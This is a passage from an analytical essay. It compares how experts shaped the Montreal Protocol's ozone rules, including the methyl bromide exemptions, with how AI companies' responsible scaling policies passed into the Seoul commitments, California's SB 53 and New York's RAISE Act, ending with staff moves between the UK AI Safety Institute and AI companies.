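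Progress then stopped for several years. New calculations predicted smaller ozone losses, the Reagan administration neglected the subject, and by 1981 ICI and the American company DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, had stopped looking for substitutes. In March 1985 governments signed a convention in Vienna that provided for research and monitoring but required no cuts. Two months later Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported a severe springtime loss of ozone over Antarctica, which the models had not predicted.

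The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 set the first binding international limits. It gave poorer countries ten extra years, restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and required a review of the evidence at least every four years. The table shows the main limits for industrialised countries as cuts from 1986 levels for CFCs and halons (related chemicals used in fire extinguishers), and from 1991 levels for methyl bromide, a pesticide.

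| Meeting | CFCs | Halons | Methyl bromide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | 20% by 1993, 50% by 1998 | freeze from 1992 | no limit |
| London, 1990 | 50% by 1995, 85% by 1997, 100% by 2000 | 50% by 1995, 100% by 2000 | no limit |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 75% by 1994, 100% by 1996 | 100% by 1994 | freeze from 1995 |
| Montreal, 1997 | unchanged | unchanged | 25% by 1999, 50% by 2001, 70% by 2003, 100% by 2005 |

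Governments thus went from promising to halve CFC production to promising to end it, and then made the deadline four years earlier. The main concession was to allow the use of substitutes called HCFCs, which destroy ozone at 2 to 10 per cent of the rate of CFCs. Governments first set 2040 as a non-binding date for ending them, and in 1992 brought it forward to 2030.

### The scientists, their allies and DuPont

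Haas's account of the ozone talks, *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), draws on more than thirty-five interviews in the United States, Britain, France and Nairobi, where UNEP has its headquarters. He argued that a transnational community of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials gathered the evidence, took it to governments and manufacturers, and affected the timing and strictness of the rules. *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, a chart based on his work, lists members including Molina, Rowland, Farman, Robert Watson of NASA, and Richard Benedick of the State Department, who was the chief American negotiator.

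This group came closer to Haas's definition of an epistemic community than the nuclear strategists did, partly because its members shared tests of validity. International assessments gave every delegation the same summary of the science. In April 1987, modellers met to run the same proposed controls through their different computer models, so a delegate who disliked the results couldn't easily blame one country's model.

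The community also had political help. Senator John Chafee had introduced bills for American action, and at a hearing in May 1987 Benedick told him, in answer to a question, that the bills were helping to negotiate a strong treaty. Foreign producers had to consider that without a treaty the United States might act alone and block their goods.

Haas listed "the capture of various decision-making channels" among the community's methods. Critics of industry lobbying also use the word "capture", but as a criticism. One scientist at a campaigning organisation told Haas that their opponents were "Martians" with different values, which suggests the scientist didn't expect to learn from them. In the network's defence, outsiders could check its main claims. In 1987, for example, aircraft flew into the Antarctic ozone hole and measured the chlorine compounds there.

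Haas thought the community's most important achievement was influencing the United States and DuPont, because their decisions changed the choices open to everyone else. DuPont had led the resistance to regulation before accepting the case for an international limit in 1986. In early March 1988 its chairman still told senators that the evidence did not call for dramatic reductions. On 15 March an international panel led by Watson reported that ozone had already declined over the northern hemisphere as well as Antarctica, and nine days later DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. Mack McFarland, its principal science adviser on the subject, had taken part in the panel's work and had studied atmospheric ozone at a government laboratory before joining the company, so the findings he had to explain to his managers came from members of his own profession.

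The rival account is that industry supported the treaty for commercial reasons. Maxwell and Briscoe, in *There's money in the air*, argue that CFCs were becoming less profitable, that DuPont had already identified promising alternatives, and that an international treaty offered it new and more profitable markets. A ban only in the United States would have let foreign competitors keep selling CFCs. Gareau adds that large producers could absorb the cost of the change more easily than small ones, and the three smallest American producers had all been sold by 1989. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, describes how the chemical companies opposed a binding treaty, came to support it, and then competed for the new market.

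I find it hard to explain the nine days by profit alone, since DuPont's commercial position was much the same on 4 March as on 24 March. But I also doubt the company would have made the announcement if it had had nothing else to sell. The new evidence probably determined when DuPont moved, and the prospect of substitutes made the move affordable. This fits James Sebenius's point in Haas's volume that, in Dunlop's summary, experts may need to bargain with other groups to turn a "natural coalition" of believers into a winning one.

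### Which numbers the negotiators looked at

The political scientist Karen Litfin (1994) disputed the idea that expert agreement produced the treaty. In *Ozone discourses*, she gave the leading role to "knowledge brokers", intermediaries who select scientific findings and put them into terms policymakers can use. On her account, the same findings could support several policies, so much depended on who framed them and how.

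A simplified example shows how framing can matter. Suppose the atmosphere holds 1,000 units of a CFC. Each year it loses 10 units, or 1 per cent, while the world emits another 60.

- If governments freeze emissions at 60, the total still rises by 50 units a year.
- If they halve emissions to 30, it rises by 20.
- To stop the rise, they must cut emissions to 10, a reduction of 83 per cent.

Analysts at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) promoted the question of what it would take to stop chlorine building up, rather than how much ozone the world would lose by 2050. Both questions rest on the same chemistry, but the ozone loss the models predicted was small and disputed, which made a freeze look prudent. The analysts' answer was a cut of about 85 per cent for the main CFCs, and it hardly depended on the disputed parts of the models.

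The ozone hole affected the talks in a similarly indirect way. Delegates agreed to leave it out of their discussions because nobody had yet established its cause, but it still shifted attention to the amount of chlorine in the air and made waiting look dangerous. The 50 per cent cut of 1987 was a compromise between the Americans, who had proposed eventual cuts of up to 95 per cent, and the European Community, which wanted far less. No scientific finding pointed to that figure. Edward Parson, who wrote a detailed history of the ozone treaties, concluded that bargaining, not science, decided what the delegates adopted in Montreal. Pielke, in *More Problems With the FJC Science Manual for Federal Judges*, also rejects the popular story that scientific consensus came first and policy followed.

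Litfin's objection succeeds against a simple version of Haas's argument, in which experts agree and governments obey. It is weaker against the version he published, because he counted officials as members of the community and many of her brokers would qualify. They still disagree about whether these people's influence came from consensus or from framing. Either way, a regulator should ask whether the experts agree, but if the influence came from framing, she should also ask who chose the question they were answering and what a different question would have yielded.

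Litfin showed that even the availability of substitutes was partly a political matter. Companies said in 1987 that there were no good alternatives to CFCs, but a company will pay to develop a more expensive chemical only if it expects the cheaper one to disappear, which depends on the law. If officials had waited for substitutes before regulating, the substitutes might never have been developed.

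### Engineers on the technical panels

The protocol's members needed advice every few years on how much further they could tighten controls, so they set up panels on atmospheric science, environmental effects, and technology and economics. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel has committees for particular uses, such as refrigeration, foams, solvents and halons. Most of the experts on the early CFC committees came from industry, because judging whether a refrigerator will run on another gas takes experience designing refrigerators. Committee members asked whether an alternative would work without substantially affecting the product's performance or reliability, but they did not weigh its cost.

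The work on solvents shows what engineers could contribute. Electronics companies cleaned circuit boards with a CFC, and American military specifications required many contractors to use it, which an atmospheric chemist would not have known. Engineers from companies, the armed forces and the EPA tested other cleaning methods against the CFC and found several that worked. The Pentagon then changed its specifications, which a company acting alone could not have achieved. Some manufacturers found that with a different solder flux they did not have to clean the boards at all.

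One person often connected these bodies. Andersen and Sherman record that Stephen Andersen was a senior manager at the EPA while he co-chaired the technology panel and its solvents committee, and was also the agency's liaison with the Department of Defense. He could learn from an engineer that a substitute worked, report it to the treaty's members, and help write the American rule that required the change. This made the process faster, but it also gave considerable influence to someone employed by a single government.

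Parson argued that the panels sped up the phase-out. In a passage that Gareau quotes, he called the requirement to reassess the evidence and then review the controls the protocol's most important achievement. Engineers joined partly because they learned from their counterparts in other companies. In their joint reports, they told governments that deeper cuts were practical. Governments agreed to those cuts, and the new deadlines created a market for the next substitute. *Eliminating Chlorofluorocarbons* (2003), a chapter of his history, covers the major changes in the science over the same years, beginning with the Antarctic ozone losses reported in 1985.

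The halon phase-out is the best evidence that knowledge of daily practice mattered. The committee's members could not agree on ending production and at first proposed a 60 per cent cut, because no other chemical put out fires as well. But only a small fraction of the halon that customers bought was used on fires, and much of the rest escaped in tests, training and accidental discharges. Fire engineers could reduce those losses and recycle the large existing stock, so industrialised countries ended halon production by 1994, two years before they ended CFC production and long before chemical replacements were fully on the market.

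It is uncertain how much time the panels saved. DuPont had already proposed in 1988 to end its own CFC production by about 2000, the date governments adopted in London. Politics also influenced the later decision to move the deadline up to 1996. In February 1992, after NASA warned that an ozone hole might open over the northern hemisphere, the Senate voted 96 to 0 for a faster phase-out, and President George H. W. Bush brought the American deadline forward to the end of 1995. Reason's *The Hole Story* (1992) complained that the danger had passed within a month. Politicians had their own reasons to hurry, and the engineers assured them in reports that factories could keep up. My guess is that the phase-out would still have happened without the panels, but some years later and with many more exceptions.

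Much of the praise for the panels also comes from people who served on or worked closely with them. *Introduction to the special issue on ozone layer protection and climate change* (Canan, Andersen and colleagues, 2015) describes its contributors as people "intimately involved" in protecting the ozone layer, and Andersen is the panel's founding co-chair. Parson's support counts for more because he wrote as an outsider.

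### Exemptions for methyl bromide

Methyl bromide is a gas that farmers pump into the soil before planting to kill pests, weeds and fungi. In 1991 the United States used about 25,000 tonnes, almost 40 per cent of the world total, and about half of that went on tomatoes in Florida and strawberries in California. Its bromine destroys ozone more efficiently than chlorine, and because the gas breaks down quickly, cutting its use helps the ozone layer within a few years. A scientific assessment in the mid-1990s estimated that ending its use by 2001 would do more for the ozone layer than any other remaining measure.

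The treaty's members set up a committee on methyl bromide much like the others, but it worked very differently. Gareau, drawing partly on Parson, describes a 65-member body that included methyl bromide producers with no plans to sell a replacement. They and many users fought for a finding that no alternatives existed. The committee's 1994 report concluded that less than 10 per cent of current use lacked alternatives, and manufacturers attacked it on publication. In 1995 most members thought a 50 per cent cut by 2001 was feasible. Some of the others thought use could be eliminated and some thought it could hardly be cut at all, so every government had an expert to cite.

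The members eventually agreed to end ordinary use of methyl bromide in industrialised countries by 2005, but they allowed "critical use" exemptions on easier terms than for CFCs. To keep using a CFC, a country had to show that the use was necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society. Asthma inhalers met this test. For methyl bromide, a country could point to a "significant market disruption", and according to the EPA the members left that finding entirely to the government that wanted the exemption. This is a clear case of dilution, because the deadline stayed in the treaty but its force depended on each applicant's assessment of its own market, such as the market for strawberries.

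By 2003 the committee had reported that workable alternatives existed for all strawberry and tomato growing. The United States responded with site-specific studies and an estimate of market disruption. Economists and scientists at the University of California, Davis, produced the estimate, partly funded by the California Strawberry Commission. When other countries hesitated, the American delegation warned that refusing an exemption could break up the domestic coalition behind the treaty. The United States received an exemption of almost 10,000 tonnes for 2005, the year use was supposed to end. Its exemption in 2007 was still more than 5,000 tonnes, while the next largest, for the European Union, was 700 tonnes.

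The growers' arguments had some merit. Soils and pests vary from farm to farm, and California itself limited how much of one leading substitute growers in a district could apply. They also faced competition from China, which used very little methyl bromide. However, an independent analysis that Gareau cites found that the eventual cost to growers would be a fraction of the estimate in the American application. Gareau later argued in *From Precaution to Profit* (2013) that economic protectionism had made the protocol as a whole a failure. That claim goes too far, since the treaty ended almost all CFC production, but protectionism is a fair description of how the exemptions began.

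The methyl bromide committee found alternatives for most uses of the chemical, but growers had no reason to want them. Halons had the poorest chemical substitutes and were phased out first, which also suggests that the availability of substitutes does not explain the difference between CFCs and methyl bromide. A ban on CFCs created a market in which DuPont and ICI expected to do well, and a refrigeration engineer who solved a problem gave his employer a product to sell. Jonathan Banks, a co-chair of the committee, observed that companies in the methyl bromide trade made no alternatives and so had no business interest in them. Under a ban, those companies would lose their product and the growers might lose customers.

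The selection of experts made this worse. The organisers of the 1989 technology assessment excluded CFC producers because they expected obstruction. They admitted producers to the committees later, when the companies had substitutes to sell, and Parson reports that the producers did not obstruct the work. Methyl bromide producers were on their committee from the start. In 1995 the technology panel recommended a smaller committee, with closer attention to whether members' employers sold alternatives. This is a better criterion for choosing experts than whether they come from industry, and it would work for AI too. An engineer who says that a safety test is impractical is more convincing if her employer would profit from making it work.

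But better appointments could not have solved the whole problem, because the exemption rule let a government use a study partly funded by its own growers to set aside the committee's advice. The exemptions shrank over time, and the last American one ran out in 2016, eleven years after the deadline.

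## How company safety frameworks passed into public commitments and law

Companies wrote the first safety limits for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. To protect the ozone layer, by contrast, governments had set the limits and engineers had advised on how industry could meet them. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that named dangerous abilities its future models might have and tied each level of danger to a set of safeguards. Other developers followed with similar documents, now usually called frontier safety frameworks. In 2025 legislators in California and New York passed bills requiring large developers to write and publish them.

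### The first responsible scaling policy

The idea developed at ARC Evals, a non-profit that tested AI models for dangerous abilities and later renamed itself METR. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) describes a policy in which a developer states what level of AI capability its current protections can handle and when going further would be too dangerous. The developer also names the tests that would give early warning, explains what it will do if they find a danger, and lets outsiders check whether it has kept its commitments.

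METR gave the example of a model that could guide a would-be terrorist through the laboratory work for a biological weapon. Its developer would have to stop users from getting that help and stop thieves from copying the model's weights, the numbers needed to run it. If the developer could not stop users from getting that help, it would have to keep the model out of use, even by its own staff. If it could not protect the weights, it would have to stop building models with that ability until its security improved.

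METR hoped to win over both people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and people who thought it too early to worry. If the tests were accurate, development would stop only where danger appeared. This policy is a good example of what Wang called a boundary object, because the two camps could both support it while expecting opposite results.

METR credited Paul Christiano with much of the intellectual content and thanked Holden Karnofsky and Chris Painter for help with framing and language. Christiano had worked with several of Anthropic's founders at OpenAI. Anthropic published its own policy on 19 September, a week before METR's post. In it, Anthropic (2023) acknowledged the framework that Christiano and ARC Evals were developing and thanked the group for "substantial advice and collaboration". ARC Evals had already tested one of Anthropic's models for the ability to act on its own,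 and it advised on the new policy's tests of that ability.

METR evaluates models, so it has an interest in rules that depend on evaluations. But it admitted that its proposal's main weakness was that nobody could be sure of building tests that caught early signs of danger without constant false alarms.

Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels, based loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous germs. It put its existing models at level 2. A level 3 model would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or show early signs of being able to copy itself and operate without human help. Anthropic defined a catastrophe as a model directly causing thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

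Developers cannot measure a model's abilities continuously during training, so Anthropic planned to test each time the effective computing power used to train a model had grown fourfold. ("Effective" means that better training methods count as well as more hardware.) It also aimed to design the tests to trigger at one-sixth of the effective computing power at which a model would become dangerous. If this margin were smaller than the gap between tests, a model could become dangerous before the next test. For example, if a model would become dangerous at 600 units, the tests should trigger at 100. A model tested at 99 units would not trigger them, but the next test would come at 396, before the model reached 600.

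If a test triggered before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic promised to pause training and investigate. After a false alarm, it would write better tests and resume training. If the model was close to the next level, training would stay paused until Anthropic had defined that level and put in place the security measures it required. If the model had already reached that level, Anthropic would lock down the weights and its leaders would consider deleting them. The one exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that it threatened imminent global catastrophe.

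These arrangements proved hard to follow exactly. A year later, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late. In one domain, it also had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold margin, because it could not confidently predict the margin with its methods. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and extended the interval between rounds from three months to six.

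METR did not expect voluntary policies to be enough, but it wanted them to give the world practice for regulation. It expected that governments would then have existing methods to start from "and people to hire", namely the staff who had run the policies. METR was planning in advance for the kind of institutionalisation that Haas described experts achieving in the past.

### From Bletchley Park to Seoul

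METR's post mentioned that Michelle Donelan, the UK technology secretary, was already discussing responsible scaling, as was a California state senator. That same month, Donelan asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies before the government's AI summit at Bletchley Park. They did so on 27 October 2023, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*.

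On the same day, the UK government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a guide to what such policies might contain. Six of its nine processes came from promises that many leading companies had made in July. The first process listed, "responsible capability scaling", was not among the six. The guide advised developers to set risk thresholds in advance, commit to particular safeguards at each threshold, and prepare to pause if a model reached a threshold before the safeguards were in place.

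The guide also gave governments a role they did not have in Anthropic's policy. Developers were to tell officials when a model reached a threshold, and again before releasing it. They were to define thresholds precisely enough that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had reached one. But the government stressed that it was not "suggesting or mandating any particular combination of policies".

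Donelan is the clearest personal link between the company policies and the guide. Christiano sat on the panel of outside experts that reviewed a separate summit paper on the risks of frontier AI (UK government, 2023). British officials were therefore listening to him that month, but this doesn't show that he influenced the guide. In its reply to the government, *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic called its commitment to pause perhaps the most notable aspect of its policy and said it would like all frontier developers to adopt such policies.

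OpenAI published a framework in December 2023 and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Days later, at the second summit, in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies, including Samsung, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai, had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Companies that had not yet published a framework promised to do so before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

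In *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), companies agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately reduced, and to explain how they chose those thresholds. They would continue to develop and deploy a model only if they assessed that the remaining risk would stay below the thresholds. In the extreme, they would not develop or deploy it at all. AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, keeps a copy of the full text.

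Geoffrey Irving worked on the Seoul wording soon after leaving DeepMind, one of the companies that signed it. He left in December 2023 to join the UK AI Safety Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models, and officially started in April 2024. In *Reflections on AISI*, he writes that officials asked for his input on the wording in his first days, to make sure the technical details were right.

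Governments hire specialists for this work because a civil servant without his background might not notice that companies could never test for a proposed threshold, or that a company could meet a loosely worded duty by doing nothing. But he was also checking terms that his former colleagues would have to follow. He does not identify any phrase as his own, so his account supports little more than the claim that he helped with the details. The finished text contains the strictest promise to stop in any of the government-backed documents up to that point, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that industry insiders had softened it.

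At Seoul, the norm reached companies on three continents and gained a deadline, along with two governments that would notice which companies missed it. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, count eleven companies that have adopted similar frameworks since Anthropic's first. But each company chose its own thresholds and decided for itself whether a model had crossed them. Governments could contribute to the thresholds "as appropriate", and a company could change its approach if it publicly explained why.

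### California and New York

California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, went beyond publication. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 and asked a group of experts for a new approach. The computer scientists Fei-Fei Li and Jennifer Tour Chayes and a former justice of the state's supreme court, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, led the group, which published its final report in June 2025.

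Wiener had introduced a new bill, SB 53, that January. The month after the report, he amended it to require large developers to publish their safety protocols, as MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* noted at the time. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing that September, states that the bill "seeks to implement the report's recommendations". The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) also says that the act adopts key elements of the report.

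So the report affected the law, although it did not supply the idea of a framework. According to the act's own findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the major developers had already made such frameworks "an industry best practice", but not all of them reported enough. The report's main contribution was probably political. Newsom had rejected a bill that restricted what companies could release, and a panel he had convened gave him good reason to sign one about transparency. This resembles Haas's case of a minister who wants expert backing for a policy she already favours.

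SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenues above $500 million. These companies must write, publish and follow a framework that describes how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk, apply safeguards, and review those safeguards when deciding whether to release a model. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance. The act also protects certain employees who report dangers.

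Legislators narrowed the bill to meet its opponents' concerns. They dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also replaced public disclosure of risk assessments for internally used models with confidential summaries sent to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Anthropic supported the bill, while two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it.

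Anthropic had a commercial reason to support the act, since it would impose on competitors a practice that Anthropic had already paid for. But the law fits poorly with Stigler's theory that large firms use regulation to keep out new ones. Legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, which spares most new entrants from the main duties. The known cuts to the bill came from its opponents' objections, while Anthropic, the company with the closest ties to the original norm, supported it.

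Cuéllar joined Anthropic in August 2026, some ten months after Newsom signed the act (San Francisco Daily Journal, *Former Justice Cuéllar joins Anthropic as global affairs chief*, 2026). The dates alone don't show whether the prospect of such a job made the report friendlier to the company, and two other people led the report with him. The move matters more for future rules, because Anthropic now employs someone who knows how the governor's advisers reasoned about a law the company has to obey.

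The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states. New York soon followed it. In June 2025, the state's legislature passed the RAISE Act, sponsored by Assembly member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes. That version, like SB 1047, would have barred large developers from releasing a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December, but only after the sponsors agreed to amendments that modeled it on SB 53.

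The amendments replaced the ban on release with a duty to publish and follow a framework. New York is stricter than California in some respects. It requires developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days unless lives are in imminent danger. The amended act also creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. The act's duties begin in January 2027.

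### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards keep the risk acceptable. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced it with a third version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Most of the stricter safeguards for future models are now in the second group, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

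Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. One is when it has a clear lead and cannot make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. The other is when all its competitors with such models have strong safeguards and its own are worse. It no longer promises to stop in the case that worried METR in 2023, in which a careful company faces careless competitors.

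Its main reason is that one company's pause might make the world less safe. If careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful set the pace, and the careful ones can no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledged in the policy that this situation had not yet arisen.

Anthropic (2026) also found its thresholds much harder to apply than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models had appeared by the time such studies ended. This weakened its case for asking governments and rivals to act, and federal politics had turned towards competition and growth. Higher levels might also require security that no single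 company could achieve alone. The research organisation RAND had described protection against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

Karnofsky, whom METR had thanked in 2023 for helping to frame the original idea, led the work on the new version. According to Williams and Freund, the old policy also gave Anthropic, which judged its own models, a reason not to declare that one had reached a threshold, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause.

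Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who followed the matter closely thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some had concluded that such promises from AI companies were worthless. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quoted an executive as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

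Williams and Freund, who work at the Centre for the Governance of AI, reacted badly to the change at first but later viewed it more favourably. They worried that Anthropic would now be more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would weaken their own promises without offering anything in return. But they had never thought a pause very likely. They also pointed out that the promise was already conditional, because a footnote in the second version, of October 2024, let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards.

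They preferred an honest policy to a promise Anthropic would not keep. They also argued that a company that blames a collective problem should push harder for regulation than Anthropic had.

METR had itself suggested an escape clause in 2023. As a last resort, a company could continue despite the danger if it had exhausted other ways of stopping its rivals, including intensive advocacy for regulation, and had told its staff, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. Anthropic kept parts of this proposal but made the exception its ordinary rule. Every three to six months, it must publish a Risk Report on its models and explain whether their benefits justify the risks. If its case for going ahead relies heavily on what competitors are doing, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report.

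This change diluted the policy, although it added more disclosure in exchange. In an April 2026 revision that it called a clarification, Anthropic added that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, which any company can do without a policy.

### What each text requires when safeguards fall short

The table traces one clause from METR's proposal through to Anthropic's current policy. It includes the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission, because companies can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Entries without quotation marks are paraphrases.

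| Text | If safeguards fall short of the risk | Kind of duty |
|---|---|---|
| METR, September 2023 | "pause further capability improvements until protective measures are sufficiently improved" | Proposal to stop |
| Anthropic, September 2023 | "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" | Company promise to stop |
| UK government, October 2023 | "Prepare to pause training runs or reduce access to deployed models" | Advice to be ready to stop |
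| Seoul commitments (AGORA), May 2024 | "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" | Public promise to stop, in the extreme |
| RAISE Act as first passed, June 2025 | do not release a model that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Legal duty to stop, removed before it took effect |
| EU code, July 2025 | go ahead only if the company finds the systemic risks acceptable | Duty to stop, for companies that sign |
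| SB 53 (AGORA), September 2025 | "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework | Legal duty to publish and to follow one's own policy |
| RAISE Act as amended, 2026 | publish and follow a framework | The same |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | "delay AI development and deployment as needed", in two situations | Conditional promise to stop, and otherwise to publish |

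The governors of California and New York both rejected restrictions on releases but accepted a requirement that companies publish safety frameworks. Newsom did this across two bills, vetoing the first and signing the second, while Hochul did it within a single act. Specialists in AI testing had helped write the earlier promises, but elected politicians made the decisive choices here, weighing safety against a large industry.

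SB 53 indirectly creates a duty to stop by requiring companies to "comply with" their own frameworks. If a company commits in its framework not to release a model above a certain threshold without a certain safeguard, it breaks the law by releasing the model without that safeguard. But the company can change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. On a plain reading, it could drop the rule, release the model and publish its reasons almost a month later. Anthropic's own policy is stricter, because it requires the company to publish a change no later than the day it takes effect.

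SB 53 had been in force for less than eight weeks when Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. The state might not have been able to enforce that promise even during those weeks, because Anthropic meets its duties under the law through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework. A company can keep its ambitious statements in a voluntary policy, outside the document that the state can enforce. Lawyers would advise almost any company to do this, which suggests that the frameworks companies write to comply with the law will tend to contain the promises they find easiest to keep.

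### Whether the law now asks for more than the companies do

For Anthropic, American law adds penalties and a wider definition of danger more than it adds safeguards. SB 53 covers risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, a much lower threshold than the thousands of deaths in Anthropic's first policy. Anthropic also has to report critical incidents to California. But it publishes its reasoning about overall risk, while much of what companies tell the state about models they use internally stays confidential.

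The law requires considerably more of developers with a thin framework or none. But according to the committee's analysis, the bill prescribes no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. A $1 million penalty is also at most 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue of any company large enough to be required to have a framework.

In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) made a reasonable case for starting this way. They examined how precisely the law should define each of the nine processes listed in the British guide. Detailed rules are easier to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage companies to tick boxes. Schuett and colleagues recommended that lawmakers begin mostly with broad principles, since regulators knew less than developers about a fast-changing field. The recommendation assumed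 that developers' incentives do not match the public interest, and it was conditional on regulators and third parties closely overseeing how companies apply the principles and on governments urgently building up their own expertise.

SB 53 gives companies the freedom that Schuett and colleagues recommended, but little of the oversight. No state official has to decide whether a company's safeguards are adequate, and legislators dropped the independent audits that might have tested this. New York's new office could become a more expert overseer.

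The EU code is stricter than Anthropic's current policy about when to stop. Anthropic signed the code, which commits it to proceed only when the risks are acceptable. Its policy now allows that it might call the risk from AI high and still go ahead because its rivals are no safer, which would be hard to reconcile with that commitment. The company still makes the first judgement of what is acceptable, so the difference will matter only if the Commission is willing to dispute that judgement.

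### Rivalry and public pressure

Companies would probably have published some kind of safety plan even without Christiano, METR or Anthropic. Companies had made safety promises to the White House in July 2023, before any of them had a scaling policy, and Donelan wanted documents to show at her summit. Anthropic's first policy cited emerging government proposals in Britain, the EU and the United States, so ideas were passing both ways between companies and governments from the start.

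The form of these plans is better evidence of the network's influence. METR's sequence of thresholds, tests, matching safeguards and a pause reappeared in the British guide about a month later and in the Seoul text the following spring. Governments under pressure to act could have chosen licences, liability for damage or mandatory insurance, but they chose a design that a few specialists had just worked out. It looked practical because one company had already adopted it.

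Haas's comparison can be roughly applied to companies. Among the leading developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before the Seoul summit, and their safety researchers had worked together or moved between the three companies. Most of the others published theirs after signing the commitments. The first few companies seem to have adopted the norm through personal ties, and the rest because governments set a deadline. The comparison is weak because the first three also had the most advanced models, and so the most reason to worry about dangerous ones.

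Anthropic hoped rivalry would create a "race to the top" in which companies copied one another's safeguards, and this happened to some extent. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks, and some companies built filters against biological weapons like the ones Anthropic switched on in May 2025. Anthropic says it could introduce those level 3 protections alone and at reasonable cost. That month it also narrowed its level 3 security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders.

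A pause is different because a company that stops loses customers to those that continue. DuPont gave up CFCs once it expected to sell the substitutes, but a developer that pauses has no substitute to sell. Competition therefore favours the less demanding parts of the norm and discourages pausing. Anthropic's current policy reflects this. If a competitor introduces a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but it will not necessarily delay a model.

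## Staff moves between the UK government and AI companies

A company that tests its own models has a commercial reason to find them safe enough to sell. In 2023 the British government set up its own body to test them. Few people outside the companies knew how to do this work, so the government recruited some of its senior testers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Rishi Sunak, who launched the body as prime minister, has since taken a job at Anthropic, as have his chief of staff and one of the body's designers.

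### The people who built the institute

In May 2023 Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind at 10 Downing Street. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the institute to that meeting, where, as Sunak recalled, the three men told him that the pace of development surprised even them. Haas expected leaders facing uncertainty to ask experts for an explanation, and in this case the people who explained the problem ran the companies that the institute would examine.

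The government created a taskforce that June and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November. Matt Clifford, a technology investor, set up much of the government's AI safety effort, including the taskforce and the Bletchley Park summit, according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*. Henry de Zoete, a start-up founder who advised the government on AI, also played a key role. He became the institute's director in August 2026, as UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* reported.

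The chair, Ian Hogarth, was another technology investor and an early backer of Anthropic. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's register, *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, he sold his shares in Anthropic and two other AI companies, Conjecture and Lakera. He also sold his stake in a fourth, Faculty, although it fell outside the taskforce's scope. He kept his shares in Stability AI but arranged to receive no personal gain from them.

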